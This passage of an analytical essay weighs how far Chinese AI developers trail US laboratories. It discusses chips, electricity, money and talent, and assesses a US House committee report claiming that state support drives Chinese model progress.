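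Some Chinese developers are more pessimistic than Stanford. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen group, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading US laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his group's computing capacity, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Tang Jie of Zhipu suggested the gap might be widening. DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 also attributes the model's narrower knowledge partly to less training compute. Developers have some reason to emphasise shortages, since they want more chips and government help, but independent tests also show that they are behind.

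### Why the gap cannot measure state support

US export controls are the biggest obstacle to interpreting the gap, because they limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Companies have responded by stockpiling and smuggling chips and by using data centres abroad, but RAND still found that the United States had much more computing capacity. China's electricity supply doesn't make up for this shortfall. The country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which Yu considers a major advantage for AI. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that cheap power cannot replace missing chips and memory, which seems the stronger argument.

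The two countries also differ in money and talent. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Yu calls talent China's "ultimate trump card", because half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born there. But many of them work outside China. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is about an eighth of the US level. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

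Chinese laboratories also gain from following, because they can learn from published methods, see which approaches work and distil US models. Comparing two models suggests how much of a shortfall in compute these advantages might offset. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. In the LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues studied, a difference that large would be worth about 11 points on the capability index, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 5 points lower than GPT-5. Its developer, Moonshot, made up the other 6 or so points, perhaps with efficient designs, three more months of progress in the field or material from stronger models. The scores don't distinguish these explanations from government help.

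In a simple model, China's lag behind the United States is the sum of delays from scarce chips, money and talent, minus the time saved by following others and by state support. If the lag is 7 months and following others saves 5, total delays of 12 months would mean that state support saved no time, while delays of 16 months would mean that it saved 4 months. Estimates of the lag alone can't distinguish between these cases.

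Comparing developers within China avoids some of the problems of comparing them with American ones, because they face the same export controls and recruit from the same universities. DeepSeek built R1 before it sought state investment, while the state laboratories no longer lead in China. This is some evidence against direct state control as a way to develop models, but it is limited because the state laboratories have different aims and DeepSeek may have benefited from public education and infrastructure.

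### The House committees' case

Two US congressional committees, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, make the strongest argument that the Chinese state is behind the companies' success. They began their investigation because they were concerned about US companies adopting Chinese models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In their November report, they say that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They also describe open-weight releases as a national strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

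Parts of this account are well supported. State funds have invested in Zhipu, subsidised computing exists, and China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But the report presents one side's case, because the committees wanted to persuade Congress to restrict Chinese models and support American alternatives, and the frontier developers they consulted compete with the Chinese companies.

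The committees also need more evidence than the fact that companies receive public money. A subsidy can keep prices low and spread a model abroad without improving the research behind it. The price war, which Beijing has not stopped, is another obvious explanation for heavy losses. Companies also have commercial reasons to release open-weight models, since free models attract users who may later pay for support or cloud computing. A national strategy can encourage these releases without having caused them.

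The committees also argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. They cite a US developer's report in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Five months may be too little time for a bank to secure its computers. But the lag is close to those that other testers have found, so it doesn't show that China has suddenly caught up.

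### State direction, open research or both

China's leading language models come mainly from private research with public support. The state sets economic goals, invests in companies and directs much of the country's domestic chip development. It does not appear to choose the leading laboratories' research goals or provide most of their budgets. China is therefore a weak test of state-directed AI research, although the state more clearly directs work in the chip industry and public laboratories.

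China is a better example of open research than of state-directed research. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu release powerful models and describe many of their methods, which other companies then use. But Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Openness also cannot explain the whole gap with the United States, because Chinese and American companies have such different access to chips.

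Both features could change. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. If the National AI Fund becomes a major investor in DeepSeek and starts to influence its research, comparing the company's progress before and after could provide better evidence about the effects of state direction. But the comparison would be difficult if the same investors also gave DeepSeek many more chips.
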